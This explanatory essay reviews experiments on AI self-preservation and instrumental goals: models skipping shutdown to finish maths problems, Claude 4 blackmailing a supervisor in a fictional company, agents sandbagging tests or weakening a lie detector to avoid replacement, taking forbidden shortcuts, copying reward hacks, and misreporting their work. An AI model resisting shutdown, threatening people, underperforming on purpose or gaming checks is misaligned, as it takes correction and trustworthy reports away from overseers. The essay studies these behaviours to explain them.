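A paperclip maximiser has its goal by definition, but researchers cannot directly inspect a language model's goals. So they put models in situations where staying switched on, taking resources or breaking a rule would be useful, and watch what the models do. Any one result has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts that a different change to the situation would stop the behaviour.

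| Explanation | Change that should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Final goal: the model wants to survive for its own sake | Removing the threat to the model |
| Instrumental goal: the model wants to finish its task | Making survival, or breaking the rule, useless for the task |
| Learned imitation: the model continues a familiar story or copies an example | Changing the story or removing the example |
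| Misread instruction: the model is trying to do what people want | Saying clearly which instruction comes first |

### Maths problems interrupted by a shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known test of shutdown resistance. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would switch the model off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

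Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instruction added that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above any other instruction.

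*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a higher peak sabotage rate for this line of work, 97 per cent, when models were explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown. Differences in the prompts may explain the gap. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurvAIval*, Schlatter and colleagues found that moving the instruction to another part of the prompt changed how often models sabotaged the shutdown.

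In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran their own version with three models. They told the models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to run the command. According to Thorstad, this removed all resistance, even when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The models also always complied when the team asked for the shutdown only after the last problem.

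These results are hard to explain by a strong final goal of survival, because such a goal would persist after the last problem. They fit the other two main explanations, that the models were confused about priorities or that finishing the task outweighed a weak instruction. A clearer instruction would help in either case, so its success doesn't show which is right. Confusion seems enough to explain the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5. It fits Grok 4 less well, because one of the instructions that Grok 4 ignored covered the exact conflict it faced. Grok 4 might still have been unsure how to comply, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test it.

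Researchers could improve the test by first asking the model which instruction has priority. If it answered correctly and then avoided shutdown, confusion about priority would not explain its behaviour. Researchers could also vary the amount of work left. If a goal of finishing the task causes the resistance, the model should resist more when fifty problems remain than when one does.

Schlatter's group, Palisade Research, also thinks a drive to complete the task is a more likely cause than a survival drive. ScienceAlert suggests this might be even more troubling, because nobody knows how to stop it. That seems too strong, given that a one-sentence instruction nearly stopped it in the worst case, but users can't be expected to foresee every conflict and write an instruction for it. If Palisade is right, the models, like Russell's coffee robot, had an instrumental reason to stay on that lasted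 only as long as the task.

Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, that this is one study of one task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the skipped shutdowns. The last point holds only for the versions with an instruction to allow shutdown. His point about harm matters most to the dispute over AI takeover, because skipping a shutdown to finish some arithmetic shows nothing about whether a model would disempower people for the same reason.

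### Blackmail in an invented company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested for more harmful behaviour in 2025 by letting 16 models send emails on their own and read sensitive data in fictional companies, according to Fortune (2026). In the scenario that attracted the most attention, Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in actual use of Claude.

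The researchers varied the model's apparent motives. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the results, the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak confidential documents. The leaks look instrumental, since the model could predict that the company would abandon its goal. The blackmail without a conflict of goals is harder to explain that way, unless the model predicted that its replacement might not do the job properly.

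A serious alternative explanation is that the model was imitating fiction. The emails include a threat to the model, a guilty secret and a deadline, as a thriller about blackmail would. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) warn in *Instrumental Choices* that tests of this kind may measure a model's willingness to play a part. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. One might have expected the opposite if it had just been acting out a story.

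Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the runs were grouped by whether the model called the scenario real. Whatever led it to do so could also have made it more likely to blackmail someone. Researchers could instead randomly assign half the runs a plain, cluttered inbox and the other half the dramatic version, with the same facts in both. They could also change which system faces replacement. If the model blackmailed the supervisor just as often to save another firm's accounting software, it would not be doing so to protect itself.

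Researchers at the University of California have found that models act to preserve other models. According to Fortune, they suggest this may come from patterns in human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers. They also suggest the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model with that aversion might resist a shutdown order without caring about its own survival.

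Zhang and colleagues note that an agent with tools can do real damage even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct. The cause of the behaviour matters more for predicting when it will recur than for judging whether it is harmful. A model copying thrillers should be dangerous in situations that resemble them, and one with an instrumental goal wherever blackmail works.

There is little evidence from ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people's interactions with AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 0.4 per cent, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. That category is much wider than shutdown resistance or blackmail, and the share depends on how the transcripts were chosen.

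### Self-preservation in the models of late 2026

There seems to be no published rerun of the maths test on the newest models, but *SurvAIval*, from November 2026, covers 15 models, several of them recent. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person presents a tool-using agent with a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand over its work or report its own mistake. Zhang and colleagues count any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the motive.

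The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models also varied widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest. In 70 per cent of the cases of self-preservation, the step that the person needed never happened, often after the agent had promised to take it.

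These rates don't estimate how often agents resist in everyday work. Zhang and colleagues designed the basic scenarios to push towards self-preservation, and the simulated person stops replying after handing over the decision. The rates also include cases where the agent hands the decision back, which may sometimes be sensible and which make up 43 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases. Some models called nearly every run a test but still showed self-preservation.

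The study's main strength is a set of paired scenarios that keep the decision the same and change who or what it affects.

| What the agent does | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers on purpose in a knowledge test | A high score leads to its replacement and deletion: 24% | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Makes labelling errors that weaken a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
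| Resists uninstalling itself | Its memory holds a free clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | Its memory holds no such notes: 10% |
| Resists a cost cut | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% | The cut removes the agent: 51% |

In the first two pairs, the agents behaved worse when the result affected them, and neither a misread instruction nor a wish to finish the task easily explains this. The last two pairs suggest motives other than self-preservation, since an agent that protects a clinic's notes may be acting out of concern for the patients, and one that defends an ordinary tool is not saving itself.

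Different changes in the stakes also affected different motives. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases in which agents cited the task and left the others unchanged. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but these reasons changed as one would expect if they were partly true.

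An agent may care about its own survival without having it as a final goal. It might avoid deletion so that it can keep helping people, or because characters in its training data fear death. To tell these motives apart, an experiment has to offer the agent a replacement that would do the same work better. An agent that cared only about the work would welcome even a slightly better successor, just as a paperclip maximiser would let itself be replaced by a machine that made more clips.

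Matteo Migliarini and colleagues (2026) built a test close to this. In *Existential Indifference*, they asked each model to judge a software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it invented costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismissed the same costs when it would be the replacement. According to Zhang and colleagues, models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. That counts against a purely instrumental motive, though a model may have doubted that such a small improvement was real. It also suggests that a large improvement can outweigh any preference for surviving.

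### Testing instrumental goals directly

In a 2025 study whose title names the paperclip maximiser, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Another model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

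*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 tasks at 16 points in its training. The model's developers trained it first on worked examples, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally by rewarding answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding.

| Stage of training | Responses judged to show instrumental behaviour |
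|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Early in training on checkable answers (step 200) | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Training for correct answers didn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was also lower at the end of training than at the start, at 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for solving maths problems give a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on long real-world tasks, where doing those things might help a model earn rewards.

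The measurements are also rough. A second model judging the same responses agreed with the first only 69 per cent of the time on average, and 55 per cent at the peak. Each response had a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If later versions reasoned at greater length, as models with this training often do, some responses may have reached the limit before describing a plan.

Some of the prompts strongly hint at the behaviour they are meant to test. One tells an AI to organise a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and to describe any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that replies with a secret plan could be following instructions or writing the story the prompt seems to call for. To test for an instrumental goal, researchers would have to remove the hint, give the model tools, and see whether it carried out a secret plan when an honest one would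 work less well.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, such as staying within a budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official method and a shortcut that was usually forbidden, such as taking credits from another team. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, and the researchers used fixed rules to check what the model had done.

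The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official method raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and raising the stakes to an existential level hardly changed the rate.

The most informative comparison involved a shortcut that the rules allowed. Agents used it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the task, and in about 0.5 per cent when it didn't. The rules allowed it in both cases, so this is good evidence that its usefulness influenced them. In 69 of the 83 forbidden shortcuts that a closer review confirmed, the agent had opened the relevant rules first. This suggests that confusion doesn't explain most of them, although the agents may not have understood the rules.

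This supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which agents sometimes break rules to get what a particular task requires, but not the idea that they gather resources for whatever they may want later. An agent with that motive might have taken spare credits or computing time that the task didn't need. But the tasks were short and the agents had no later projects to save for, so they had little reason to do so. A fairer test would give an agent a series of unrelated tasks and let it keep what it gathered.

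The models were also easy to discourage from taking the shortcut. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, they took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official method was blocked. A reminder of the policy and an approved way to report that the task was stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. If the models had a powerful goal of completing the task, being able to report failure should have made little difference. They seem to have been looking for an acceptable way to end the job.

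### How far models go to pass a test

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 got round a broken hacking exercise, an early example of a model going to unexpected lengths for a narrow objective. According to OpenAI's account, which Yudkowsky quotes, o1 briefly tried to repair the exercise, then restarted it in a way that directly revealed the answer. OpenAI said its test systems remained secure.

Yudkowsky blames o1's training, which rewarded it for reaching correct answers and so taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. That explains its persistence, and o1 clearly restarted the exercise to get the answer. But hacking contests are about finding unexpected ways in, so o1 may have treated this one as allowed. OpenAI could have tested that by repeating the exercise with a clear rule against leaving the target system. The blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are a similar experiment, and most of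 the newer models obeyed the rule.

A model that obeys the rules when it works alone may break them when it is among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An agent could either report the fault or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

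In the main experiments, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating, but much less once a cheat had been recorded as accepted.

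Vaid considers whether a teammate's cheat leads agents to cheat by giving permission or by showing them how. The experiments suggest that both matter. When lone agents were told that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had neither this message nor an example. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents also copied many cheats marked as rejected in the record, which permission can't explain.

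Most of this cheating looks like learned imitation combined with doubt about which rule counted. Cheating was also instrumental, since it was the only way to pass, but that was equally true for the agents that worked alone, and they rarely cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

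One could test whether agents wanted a passing result or were just following the group by reversing the incentives, so that teammates' cheating lowers their scores. An agent that wanted to pass would refuse to copy them, so copying would indicate conformity.

Companies now find related problems in their own most advanced systems. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and found the model willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work,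 in a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

This shows that such behaviour can be serious enough to stop a commercial release, but not why the model behaved that way. The model may have gone beyond its instructions to finish the task, or because it guessed wrongly what the user wanted. Its inaccurate reports could be deliberate concealment, or a habit from training that rewarded reports of success. OpenAI could compare the model's reports on jobs where it broke a rule with its reports on jobs where it only failed. A general habit of claiming success would be the more likely explanation if it misreported both equally often. If it misreported mainly the broken rules, that would suggest it was hiding them.
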